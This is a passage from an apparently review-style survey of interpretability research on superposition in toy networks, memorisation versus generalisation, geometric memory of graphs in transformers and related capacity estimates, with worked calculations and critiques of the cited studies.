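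*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three assessments that Anthropic invited. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in a common working memory, but thinks the lens only roughly approximates it and will miss concepts that lack their own token and sometimes flag irrelevant ones. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so those cases do not clearly show two steps.

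The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see many parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace, but point out that the J-space has no dedicated units and lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the workspace in the brain. They also asked for evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. Representations in early layers changed smoothly with the mixture, while those from about 38% of the way through the network switched sharply to one country or the other. The switch also appeared in the full residual stream vectors, so it does not depend on the lens.

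Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long question whether the J-space is a single mechanism. The lens selects directions with large average effects on future tokens, so its vectors might have wide influence for many unrelated reasons. This weakens one structural argument for the workspace, which is that feed-forward layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. The selection effect explains the spider result less convincingly, because nothing in the definition of the lens links "ant" to the answer 6. Gurnee and colleagues also identified attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content between positions. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which the model reported a concept inserted into its stream from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not cause a similar drop. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive,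 because the heads were chosen by average scores and may each carry only fragments of the J-space. They accept that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but are not yet convinced that these form a unified system.

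## Small models that store general features or single examples

The 2021 framework predicted that transformers store more features than they have dimensions. This is hard to check in a real model because nobody knows in advance which features it represents. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built small networks and chose the features themselves. When they later trained such networks on limited data, the hidden vectors formed regular patterns that corresponded to single training examples instead of features.

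### How sparse features share dimensions

The network in Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, receives a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. It compresses them into m numbers, usually far fewer than n, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The i-th column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b adds a learned bias to each output. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, giving more weight to more important features.

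Without the ReLU, superposition does not pay. For equally important features, the loss of a linear network behaves like

Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The first sum penalises missing features and the second penalises overlaps. Suppose there are two features and one hidden dimension. W = (1, 0) represents only the first feature and has a loss of 1. W = (1, −1) represents both features, in opposite directions, and has a loss of 2.

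The ReLU changes this result. With W = (1, −1) and no bias, the input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8), which the ReLU turns into (0.8, 0). The input (0, 0.5) also comes back correctly. Errors occur only when both features are present. For example, (0.8, 0.5) comes back as (0.3, 0).

Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, sharing the dimension gives an average error of p²/3, while representing one feature and always guessing the average for the other gives p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 its error is about 19 times smaller.

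The trained networks had two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, the networks represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity they represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% they represented all five as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, a feature of strength 1 contributes 0.31 to each neighbour's output and −0.81 to the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, but a negative bias is needed to remove the positive ones. If the vectors are lengthened to a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is set to −0.45, the model reconstructs a lone feature of strength 1 exactly, but the bias makes it reconstruct a feature of strength 0.5 as 0.28.

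Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature gets by its dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. It is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for a corner of a pentagon. In larger networks the values clustered at fractions like these, because the features split into small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. The researchers suspected that such neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model.

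In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) describe a less regular arrangement in wider networks. They trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with substantial vectors and one with almost none, although all the features had the same statistics. Wider networks represented more features, and those beyond a critical width represented all of them. Guo and colleagues predicted this behaviour by treating the overlaps between vectors as random noise, without assuming that the vectors form polygons. Their critical width grows as k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is 265, up to a constant factor. When some features were more common than others, narrow networks were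 more likely to represent the common ones.

### From examples to features as the dataset grows

These experiments used an unlimited supply of new inputs, so the networks had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, instead trained networks on a fixed set of T examples. They used n = 10,000 features with a sparsity of 0.999, so about ten features were active in each example, and scaled every example to length 1. Most of their networks had only m = 2 hidden dimensions, which let them plot the hidden space directly.

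For each network, they plotted the 10,000 columns of W, which are the feature vectors, and separately plotted the T hidden vectors hᵢ = WXᵢ, where Xᵢ is a training example. With small datasets, the feature vectors showed no clear pattern, but the hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example.

A short calculation shows why a polygon can store the examples. Suppose that no two examples share a feature, which makes them perpendicular, and that their hidden vectors are evenly spaced on a circle of radius r. With W = Σ hᵢXᵢᵀ and b = −c Σ Xᵢ, the output for example j is

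x′ = Σᵢ max(hᵢ · hⱼ − c, 0) Xᵢ.

This equals Xⱼ if r² − c = 1 and the nearest neighbours contribute nothing, which requires r² cos(2π/T) = c. Together these conditions give

r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T)).

Two dimensions can therefore hold any number of such examples, given unlimited numerical precision. The network receives only one example at a time, so the stored examples never interfere with each other as simultaneous features do. However, the vectors have to get longer as the number of examples grows, and the radius of the circle increases from 1.2 for five examples to 6.8 for 30 and about 225 for 1,000. The examples can be in any order around the circle, so their positions carry no information about how they are related, unlike positions in geometric memory.

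With large datasets, the regular pattern appeared in the feature vectors. Five of them formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995 features. This fits Guo and colleagues' formula, which gives a critical width of about 69 for ten active features out of 10,000, far above the two dimensions available. The hidden vectors also formed a pentagon, because nearly every example contained at most one of the five features.

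Henighan and colleagues extended the dimensionality measure to examples by replacing the feature vectors in the formula with hidden vectors. In a polygon of T examples, each example has dimensionality 2/T, and the small networks matched this value. In the networks trained on large datasets, the examples had very low dimensionalities. The five features had high dimensionalities, though below the 2/5 that each would have in an ideal pentagon.

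Between these two regimes, the average error on new examples rose before it fell. This pattern, called double descent, means that adding training data can make a network worse. Henighan and colleagues also found it when they increased the number of hidden dimensions, and a larger network sometimes did worse than a smaller one on the same data. The effect depended on the length of training and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

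Independent researchers replicated the main pattern, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported the same three regimes but measured errors of up to 5,000 in the middle one, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has an error of exactly 1. The original peak was therefore only about 1% worse than no reconstruction. The general solution was hardly better than outputting zeros. Five of 10,000 equally common features account for an average of 0.05% of an example's squared length, so even perfect reconstruction of those five would leave an error of about 0.9995.

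Jermyn also investigated what determines the dataset size at which networks switch from storing examples to storing features. Stronger weight decay had no visible effect, though it should have made the switch happen with fewer examples if networks switched because weight decay prevented them from storing more. Across networks trained with very different sparsities, the switch came when each feature had appeared in roughly ten examples, which takes a dataset of about 10,000 examples at a sparsity of 0.999. This rule held less well in networks with more hidden dimensions.

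Repeating a single example produced a mixture of the two kinds of storage. Jermyn included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000 examples. The network learned four general features and stored the repeated example in its own direction, in place of the fifth. Two or three repetitions were not enough to do this. A network can therefore learn general features from most of its data and still memorise the part that is repeated most often.

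The middle regime turned out to be largely a failure of optimisation. In preliminary experiments reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained the networks again with various learning rates. Memorising gave the lowest training error for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples, far beyond the size at which the original networks had switched to storing features. The original networks seem to have generalised partly because training failed to find the memorising solution.

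As datasets grew from about 1,000 to 500,000 examples, the best networks also switched from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples that shared features. Two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, but in a dataset of 1,000, each example overlaps with about ten others, which makes exact storage harder. The direction for a cluster defined by one shared feature is close to the direction for that feature, so memorising and generalising are harder to tell apart here than the polygons suggest.

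### A layout that forms early in training and later fades

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) studied the same contrast over the course of training, in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The grammar has 250 tokens, 50 in each of five categories (M, N, P, Q and U). An N token always follows an M token, and a Q token always follows a P token. The U tokens are background noise. Half of the 10,000 five-token sequences contain only U tokens, and each of the others includes one of the 5,000 possible MN or PQ pairs. Wang and colleagues trained the models on 80% of the sequences, so some pairs never appeared in training although their individual tokens did.

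At each checkpoint they averaged the input embeddings of the M tokens to get a centre M_c, did the same for the P tokens to get P_c, and drew a line between the two:

x(t) = (1 − t)M_c + tP_c, with t from 0 to 1.

The points on this line are artificial tokens that were not in the training data. Wang and colleagues inserted 200 of them into sequences of U tokens and calculated the total next-token probability that the model gave to all N tokens and to all Q tokens. If the model had only stored a response for each real token, there would be no reason to expect a sensible response to these points.

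In the largest model, with four layers and 128 dimensions, an ordered layout appeared by iteration 300. The model predicted N tokens from points near the M centre and Q tokens from points near the P centre, and its predictions changed smoothly in between. This layout had deteriorated by iteration 76,000 and later vanished, so that the model assigned very low probabilities to N tokens even at the M centre. The layout faded only partly in a model with 32 dimensions and remained stable in one with 8, but the 8-dimensional model trained for only 5,000 iterations, compared with 500,000 for the other two.

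The main text describes the loss in the largest model as total destruction. The appendix covers three training runs and describes a weaker and more fragmented response, which is the safer description. The layout formed within three passes through the data and had deteriorated after about 600 passes, given 64 sequences per iteration and 8,000 training sequences.

Wang and colleagues conclude that early training organises the whole representation space and that the regions between tokens later become meaningless, but one line between two averages is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The average may also stop representing its category well. If the 50 M embeddings became perpendicular while keeping equal lengths, their average would have only 1/√50, or 14%, of that length, and would lie almost as far from each token as the origin does. The model could then respond badly to the average but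 still respond sensibly to points near each M token. Fifty vectors can all be perpendicular to each other in 128 dimensions but not in 32 or 8, which might help explain why the largest model lost its layout most completely. Testing points between pairs of M tokens, or rescaling the average to the length of a typical token embedding, would help show whether the regions between tokens become meaningless.

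The real tokens give mixed evidence about generalisation. When the largest model was given an M token from a held-out pair, the total probability it assigned to N tokens fell late in training but stayed well above chance. This total cannot show whether the model still generalises to the held-out pairs, because each M token appeared with about 40 of the 50 N tokens in training. A model that had memorised those 40 and ruled out the other ten could still assign N tokens a total probability of 1.

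### Counting memorised bits

A second experiment separates memorisation from knowledge of the grammar by counting bits. If a model assigns probability p to a string, an ideal code based on the model needs −log₂ p bits to record it. The grammar has 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Each string contains one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a U token at either the beginning or the end.

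A model that knows nothing gives all 60 tokens the same probability at each of the six positions, which costs

6 log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.

The grammar allows 2 × 10⁶ strings, because there are ten choices for each of six tokens and two possible positions for U. A model with perfect knowledge of the grammar, but none of which strings appeared in training, therefore needs

log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits.

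Perfect generalisation reduces a string's code length from 35.44 to 20.93 bits, a change of −14.51 bits. If the average change for the training strings is below −14.51 bits, the model must also have stored information about which strings were in its training data.

The training set contained 1,000,000 of the 2,000,000 possible strings. A model that spread all its probability evenly over these strings would need log₂ 10⁶ = 19.93 bits for each, a change of −15.51. Complete memorisation can therefore improve the average by only one bit over perfect knowledge of the grammar. The threshold of −14.51 also misses some memorisation, because a model that knows the grammar imperfectly could remember some strings and still have an average above it.

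Early in training, the scores for training strings and held-out strings fell together towards −14.51 in all three models that Wang and colleagues tested. The smallest model's scores stayed near that value. In the largest model, with four layers and 64 dimensions, the scores for training strings fell below it, while the model came to give held-out strings much lower probabilities. Since the scores for training strings could improve by at most one bit, most of a large gap must come from the model's growing errors on held-out strings. By the end of training, this model gave almost every sampled training string a higher probability than the held-out strings, whereas early on it had favoured neither group by much.

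Wang and colleagues present their results as an alternative to the account in Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), *How much can language models memorize?*, in which models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise. Morris and colleagues measured capacity by removing any possibility of generalising and estimating how much information a model could still store about its particular dataset. They found that GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 kilobytes for a model with a million parameters.

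The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues trained models on datasets of increasing size and describe what happens as the data outgrow the model, while Wang and colleagues describe the order of events within one training run. The model with 64 dimensions in the bit-counting experiment has roughly 205,000 parameters, which gives it a capacity of about 0.7 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Its training strings would take 35 million bits to record without any knowledge of the grammar, far more than it can store, so it should generalise on either account.

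The first experiment is a better test. Its largest model has about 850,000 parameters and an estimated capacity of 3.1 million bits, while the 8,000 training sequences take at most 0.32 million bits. The model could have memorised them all, yet an ordered layout formed within three passes, which counts against the idea that a model must fill its capacity before it starts to generalise. The later decline is still compatible with the finding about dataset size, since a model with spare capacity ended up relying more on memorisation.

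These estimates are rough because capacity per parameter varies with the task and method. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found a limit of 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to memorise random labels. Even at the lowest rate, the largest model in the first experiment could hold twice the information in its training sequences.

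Song and Ye tested directly whether spare capacity leads to memorisation. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible problems. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 problems, and memorising each answer takes log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits, because the vocabulary also includes two symbols. A model with 55,000 parameters should be able to store the total of about 43,000 bits. Models with estimated capacities well above the size of their dataset solved new problems as soon as they had learned the training problems. Only considerably larger models consistently memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking.

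Song and Ye explain this as a race between two processes. They measured how long each model took to generalise and how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Memorisation time rose steeply with f, the size of the dataset divided by the model's capacity:

epochs ≈ 12.07 e^(11.11f).

A model with twice the capacity it needs (f = 0.5) takes about 3,100 passes through the data to memorise them, while one with ten times the capacity (f = 0.1) takes 37. Above a certain size, models therefore memorise faster than they generalise. For ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking became consistent, although it was typically 48% higher. This may explain why Wang and colleagues could observe generalisation first while grokking networks memorise first. The order depends on the relative speed of the two processes,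 not just on whether the model has enough capacity to memorise.

### From toy networks to large models

The amount of superposition in a toy network depends partly on its training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used networks with 10,240 features and up to 1,024 hidden dimensions. It set weight decay to 0.1 for weak superposition and to −1.0, which encourages weights to grow, for strong superposition. Toy networks therefore show that both regimes are possible, but the degree of superposition in a large model has to be measured in that model. Elhage and colleagues also called it very unclear what their results imply for real networks.

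Features and examples are also harder to tell apart in a language model. In the toy network, an example is one complete input with one hidden vector, and the researchers know all its features. A language model might spread a memorised passage over the vectors of many tokens, and many of the passage's words would be predictable from general patterns even without memorisation.

The numerical thresholds are unlikely to apply to large models. The thresholds of ten occurrences for a feature and five repetitions for an example came from networks with two hidden dimensions, and the first was already less exact in wider networks. The ordered layout disappeared after hundreds of passes through a tiny dataset with no weight decay, while developers usually train large models on most of their text only a few times. Passages that occur many times in the training data resemble the toy experiments more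 closely, especially the one in which a repeated example displaced a general feature.

The repeated-example result suggests a test for whether a large model stores a duplicated passage as a single example. If it does, the model should have a direction that is active for that passage and almost nothing else. Removing that direction should stop the model from reproducing the passage but leave its predictions for similar text unchanged. A regular arrangement of vectors would not be enough evidence, since in the toy networks the same pentagon could represent five features or five memorised examples.

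## How transformers arrange the nodes of a memorised graph

Some facts, such as the capitals of countries, follow no general pattern, so a model has to memorise each one separately. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to memorise graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The models' embeddings came to reflect the shape of the whole graph, including the distances between nodes that never occurred together in training. This result challenges researchers' usual assumption that a model stores memorised facts as a table of pairs and places the items arbitrarily, much as the toy networks could place memorised examples around a circle in any order.

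### Lookup tables and maps

In a training example, the model receives a node u and has to predict one of its neighbours, v. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of u and f(u)[v] the logit for v. In associative memory,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W ≈ Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all edges (a, b). The embeddings are random or perpendicular and only label the nodes, while the matrix W holds the facts. If the embeddings have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, the logit is 1 for every stored edge and 0 for every other pair.

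Geometric memory needs no such matrix. In its simplest form,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v),

and the embeddings are arranged so that this product reflects how many steps separate u and v. One way to find such an arrangement uses the graph's Laplacian L, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. If a vector x assigns one number to each node, then

xᵀLx = Σ (xᵤ − xᵥ)²,

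summed over the edges. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore change little from one node to the next. The very smallest eigenvalue belongs to a constant vector, which says nothing about the graph.

For the chain A–B–C–D, the next eigenvector is about (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). If each node's embedding is its entry in this vector, multiplying A's embedding by those of B, C and D gives 0.18, −0.18 and −0.43. These products decrease with distance from A, even though A never occurs with C or D in training. A lookup table would give 1, 0 and 0, with the same value for C and D.

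This one-dimensional map doesn't yet store the edges correctly, because a node's product with itself can exceed its product with a neighbour. The last eigenvector of the chain, about (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), changes sign at every step. Subtracting the products along this zigzag direction corrects the scores for B:

| Score when the input is B | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
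| First non-constant eigenvector | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| The same, minus the zigzag direction | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

The corrected scores only separate neighbours from other nodes, as a lookup table does, but the first coordinate of the embeddings still puts the nodes in order. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such zigzags in networks that can subtract a direction in this way. The zigzags became much weaker when they added training examples in which a node follows itself, as expected if the zigzags stop the network from repeating its input.

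For this reason, Noroozizadeh and colleagues also count an arrangement as geometric memory if the logits do not reflect distance but a probe could recover it from the embeddings in any layer. This broader definition is harder to test, and they say they do not know how to separate the two kinds of storage in a deep network.

### Finding a path from its last node

The main experiment uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. Suppose two of the paths are R–a–b–c and R–p–q–r. Given the last node c, the model has to produce the whole path R, a, b, c. The only choice is the first step after the root, because only one node can follow at each later step.

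A model with a lookup table would have to find the node before c, then the node before that, and so on back to a, without writing down the intermediate nodes. Learning to chain lookups like this should be very hard. With k possible operations at each of n stages, there are kⁿ sequences of operations, and a partly correct sequence predicts the first step no better than a wrong one. Gradient descent therefore has no signal to guide it towards the correct sequence. This argument is intuitive, since most existing proofs of such difficulty concern the hardest function in a class and do not apply to one particular task.

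Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the original task to make models trained on next-token prediction fail. They put a new graph in every prompt, and the models did no better than guessing, even with small graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one fixed graph and trained the model on all its edges, in both directions. They also trained it on path-finding examples for 75% of the paths and tested it on the rest, which it had seen only as separate edges.

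Accuracy on unseen paths reached up to 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. With 10,000 paths to choose from, a random guess at the first step would be right once in 10,000 attempts. The result held for a 12-layer transformer and for Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence without attention. The models could also learn the first step when the path-finding loss covered that step alone, so they did not need to train on the later, easier steps to learn it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the longest task as a tenfold composition, but their path length includes the root, so the model has to go back eight steps from the last node to reach the first node after the root.

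A map makes this task much easier. If the nodes of each path lie close to one another, the last node's embedding identifies the path, and the model only has to find the root's neighbour that best matches it. To test whether the map mattered, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the transformer's embeddings at random values. The model then failed the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. This fits the argument about lookup tables, although one failed set-up does not prove that no model could learn to chain them.

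The models needed edges in both directions to succeed on the large graphs. Those trained on forward edges alone did poorly at producing paths in either direction, but small transformers still formed maps from edges in one direction. The large models may have lacked a map or been unable to use it. On a harder graph whose paths keep branching, the transformer did better than chance, but the task was much harder when the test paths came from branches with no path-finding examples.

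### The embeddings of memorised graphs

Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for a map directly by comparing the embedding of each path's last node with the embedding of every path's first node after the root. The heatmap had a clear diagonal, so the two ends of the same path were more alike than the ends of different paths, even though they are several steps apart and no edge joins them. An offset shared by all the embeddings can inflate cosine similarities across the whole heatmap, but it could not produce a diagonal.

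The diagonal remained in models trained only on edges, where it was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. When one of these models was then trained to predict the first step of a path, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before its performance collapsed. This suggests that the model had formed the map before it saw any path-finding examples, but that the map was easy to damage.

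They also trained much smaller networks on the edges of four small graphs, including a 4 × 4 grid and a cycle of 15 nodes. Three-dimensional plots of the embeddings resembled the graphs. But these plots cannot show that a map is global, because most were made with UMAP, which may itself add global structure. Suppose the three nodes of a chain have the embeddings (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the two end nodes have a cosine similarity of 0, so the embeddings record only the edges. A plot that keeps neighbours together could still show the nodes in a line.

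Cosines between all pairs of nodes are better evidence. In the transformer trained on the cycle, they fell gradually from a node's neighbours to the node opposite it. The test can still miss distances that a network has stored, because they may be in a form that its cosines don't reveal, as in the last row of the table above.

### Four explanations that do not suffice

Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered several reasons why a model might learn a map rather than a lookup table. Training on path-finding examples might encourage it to learn distances, but maps also formed when models were trained only on edges, so this cannot be a general explanation.

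The models probably don't form maps for lack of capacity to store a lookup table. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) still uses the lookup account, and credits Nichani and colleagues with showing that a shallow transformer can store facts this way with a capacity nearly proportional to its number of parameters. The 12-layer transformer has about 21 million weights outside its embeddings. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the lowest of the earlier estimates, it could store over 16 million bits, while a table of 50,000 edges in both directions takes about 1.6 million. The small networks provide more direct evidence. They could memorise every edge with their embeddings frozen and one trainable layer between them, so they had the capacity for a lookup table. With trainable embeddings they still formed maps, in some cases with 512 dimensions for 15 nodes and no weight decay or dropout to discourage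 a table.

Gradient descent can find a lookup table very easily. If W starts at zero and the loss is −Σ f(u)[v] over the edges, the gradient with respect to W is −Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ, so a single step is enough to store the whole table. With the usual cross-entropy loss, small 512-dimensional networks with frozen embeddings memorised the edges in two steps, whereas networks with trainable embeddings took about 100 steps to form a map, or about 200 in some runs.

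This comparison is imperfect because the two-step result came from networks that could not change their embeddings and used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a map to form. Two of the small graphs took about 500 steps to memorise with frozen 32-dimensional embeddings and a learning rate of 0.01. The experiments show that networks can find a lookup table quickly, which makes its absence puzzling, but they do not show that it is always the quicker solution.

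The last explanation is that training favours the more compact solution. A table needs about |E| log₂|V| bits for |E| edges and |V| nodes. For a graph with 10,000 paths and 50,001 nodes, that is 0.78 million bits if edges are stored in one direction and 1.56 million if they are stored in both. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that a map needs roughly |V| log₂ d log₂ ℓ bits for d paths of length ℓ, or 1.7 million here, so the map saves no space. No edge in this graph can be predicted from the others, so the map lacks the usual advantage of a general rule, which is normally far shorter than a list of examples.

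They reach a similar conclusion for the size of the weights. The squared weights of a table add up to at most |E|, or twice that for both directions. Those of a map add up to at least about |V|, which is nearly the same as |E| for these graphs. The figure for the table leaves out the embeddings because they are arbitrary. Counting them, with length 1 each, would add another |V|. A penalty on all the weights could therefore favour the map by a modest factor, but this cannot explain the maps that formed without weight decay.

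The size of the initial embeddings may matter more than any of these factors. Their coordinates were normally drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 1 for the 15-node cycle and used a low learning rate, the network learned a lookup table with nearly perpendicular embeddings instead of a map. A much higher learning rate, strong weight decay, or dropout with a slightly higher learning rate restored the map. Large random embeddings already work well as labels, so training may change them little, but the experiments do not establish why the initial size matters.

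### Spectral bias

To study how a map forms, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a network with nothing but an embedding table, based on Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. The logit for a pair of nodes is simply the product of their embeddings. Let V be the matrix with one embedding in each row, T the true probabilities of the next node and P the model's predicted probabilities. A training step with learning rate η changes V by

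ΔV = ηCV, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ.

If the initial embeddings are long and nearly perpendicular, each node predicts itself, so P is close to the identity matrix and C is close to the negative of a Laplacian. Each step then multiplies the embeddings' component along an eigenvector of C by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. For the 15-node cycle, λ is −0.17 for the smoothest non-constant directions and −3.96 for those that zigzag most. If C stayed fixed, 100 steps at η = 0.01 would shrink the components along the smoothest of these directions to 84% of their initial size and those along the most zigzagging directions to 2%.

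C changes because the nodes become less likely to predict themselves as their embeddings become less orthogonal. Its eigenvalues move towards 0, and those of the smoothest directions reach it first. Training stops once only these directions remain in the embeddings and C no longer affects them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this preference for a few leading eigenvectors a spectral bias. In their experiments, it reduced 100-dimensional embeddings of the cycle to two dimensions without any limit on the width or penalty on the weights.

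Very small initial embeddings lead to the same directions through a different mechanism. They make all the predictions almost equal, which gives λ = 1.83 for the smoothest directions of the cycle and −1.96 for the strongest zigzags, so the smooth components grow and the zigzags shrink.

The smooth directions also explain how a model can learn distances from edges alone. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each linked pair, and its ℓ-th power gives the number of ℓ-step routes between any two nodes. Raising a matrix to a power raises its eigenvalues to that power, so an eigenvalue twice as large as another becomes 64 times as large in the sixth power. Directions with slightly larger eigenvalues in the adjacency matrix therefore dominate its higher powers, which count longer routes.

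This account assumes that the eigenvectors of C stay the same throughout training, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but could not derive. Very long training may also collapse all the embeddings onto the constant vector, so the map may depend on stopping training before then. More importantly, this network has no matrix W between its embeddings and can hold a lookup table only in special cases. It shows how a map can form, but not why a transformer that could use a table forms a map instead. The transformer's maps were less tidy than the simple network's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that some associative memory is mixed in with them.

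### Random facts in learned embeddings

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues extended the idea to facts with several relations, such as a person's birthplace and occupation, in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026). They randomly assigned attributes to 4,096 subjects, separately for each relation, and trained one-layer transformers to recall them. With 16 relations, a model with trainable embeddings needed at most 128 dimensions for perfect recall, and one with frozen embeddings needed at least 512. In a further test with eight relations, the number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trainable. When they were frozen, it grew in proportion to the number of subjects or to its square root, depending on the width of the feed-forward network.

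Capacity can therefore favour learned embeddings in a narrow model, though it does not explain the maps of small graphs. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar, so the learned solution is no more compact overall. It stores the facts in the embedding table instead of the feed-forward weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues could read each attribute from a subject's embedding with a linear probe. To test how the model used this information, they froze a trained model, invented new random facts and calculated embeddings to encode them. The model recalled many of the new facts without further training. Its feed-forward network had evidently learned to select the attribute for the requested relation from any suitable embedding, rather than storing particular answers.

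Models with too few dimensions gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation in 78 to 84% of their errors, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At similar accuracy, this mistake made up 84% of errors for a model with trainable embeddings and 39% for one with frozen embeddings, so it is more typical of learned embeddings but not unique to them.

These results support the claim that embeddings can hold memorised facts, but they are weaker evidence for global maps, because each embedding combines the subject's own attributes and need not reflect longer chains of relations. The evidence from large models is only correlational. Across five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, linear probes could often recover real facts from the vector at the last token of a name. The probes worked best 50 to 80% of the way through the network and considerably less well on the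 input embeddings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that their results come from symbolic tasks and small or medium-sized models, and that extending them to natural language is far from straightforward.

### Changing a memorised fact

If a model stores facts as a map, changing one fact may disturb others. Suppose we replace the edge C–D in the chain A–B–C–D with an edge between D and A. In a lookup table with perpendicular embeddings, we subtract one term from W and add another, and the remaining edges keep their scores. But the new chain is D–A–B–C, so every node on a map has to move. In the one-dimensional version, the product of A's and B's coordinates falls from 0.18 to −0.07, even though the edge between them hasn't changed.

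*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studied this problem in transformers trained on synthetic graphs of facts. "Shattering" refers to the damage that an edit can do to the arrangement of a model's representations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite the paper's finding that models are difficult to edit once they have memorised cyclic graphs, and they suspect that geometric storage is the reason. They also suggest that it could lead models to invent links between items that lie close together, and could make unlearning harder. For instance, a deleted edge might be recoverable from the positions of the other nodes. They did not test these consequences, or the more hopeful suggestion that geometric storage could help a model discover connections between facts scattered through its training data.

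### Memorisation with structure

The path-star graph shows that a model can arrange vectors in an orderly way when it has only memorised, although people often take such order as a sign that the model has found a general pattern. No edge in the graph can be predicted from the others, so the model has to memorise each one. But the edges together determine the distance between every pair of nodes, and the model can represent those distances without having found a rule that would shorten the list of edges.

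*For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* also links memorisation to structure, in language models trained repeatedly on the same text. The models memorised different parts of a mixed dataset in separate bursts, and the patterns they learned easily tended to help with new data, while more complex ones did not. The pentagons in the toy networks showed that an orderly arrangement alone cannot distinguish memorisation from generalisation, so researchers have to test the model on facts that its training data do not determine. An unseen path in the path-star task is not such a test, because the model has memorised all of the path's edges.

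## Dimension across layers, during training and in memorised text

In the studies of toy networks and memorised graphs, researchers knew what the model had stored and could look for how it was arranged. Nobody has a full list of what a model trained on ordinary text has stored, so several studies use a cruder measure, the number of dimensions that a set of vectors occupies. One study links high dimension to abstraction, another links rising dimension to memorisation, and two more link memorisation to low dimension. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure dimension in different ways and on different sets of vectors.

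### Two ways to count dimensions

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

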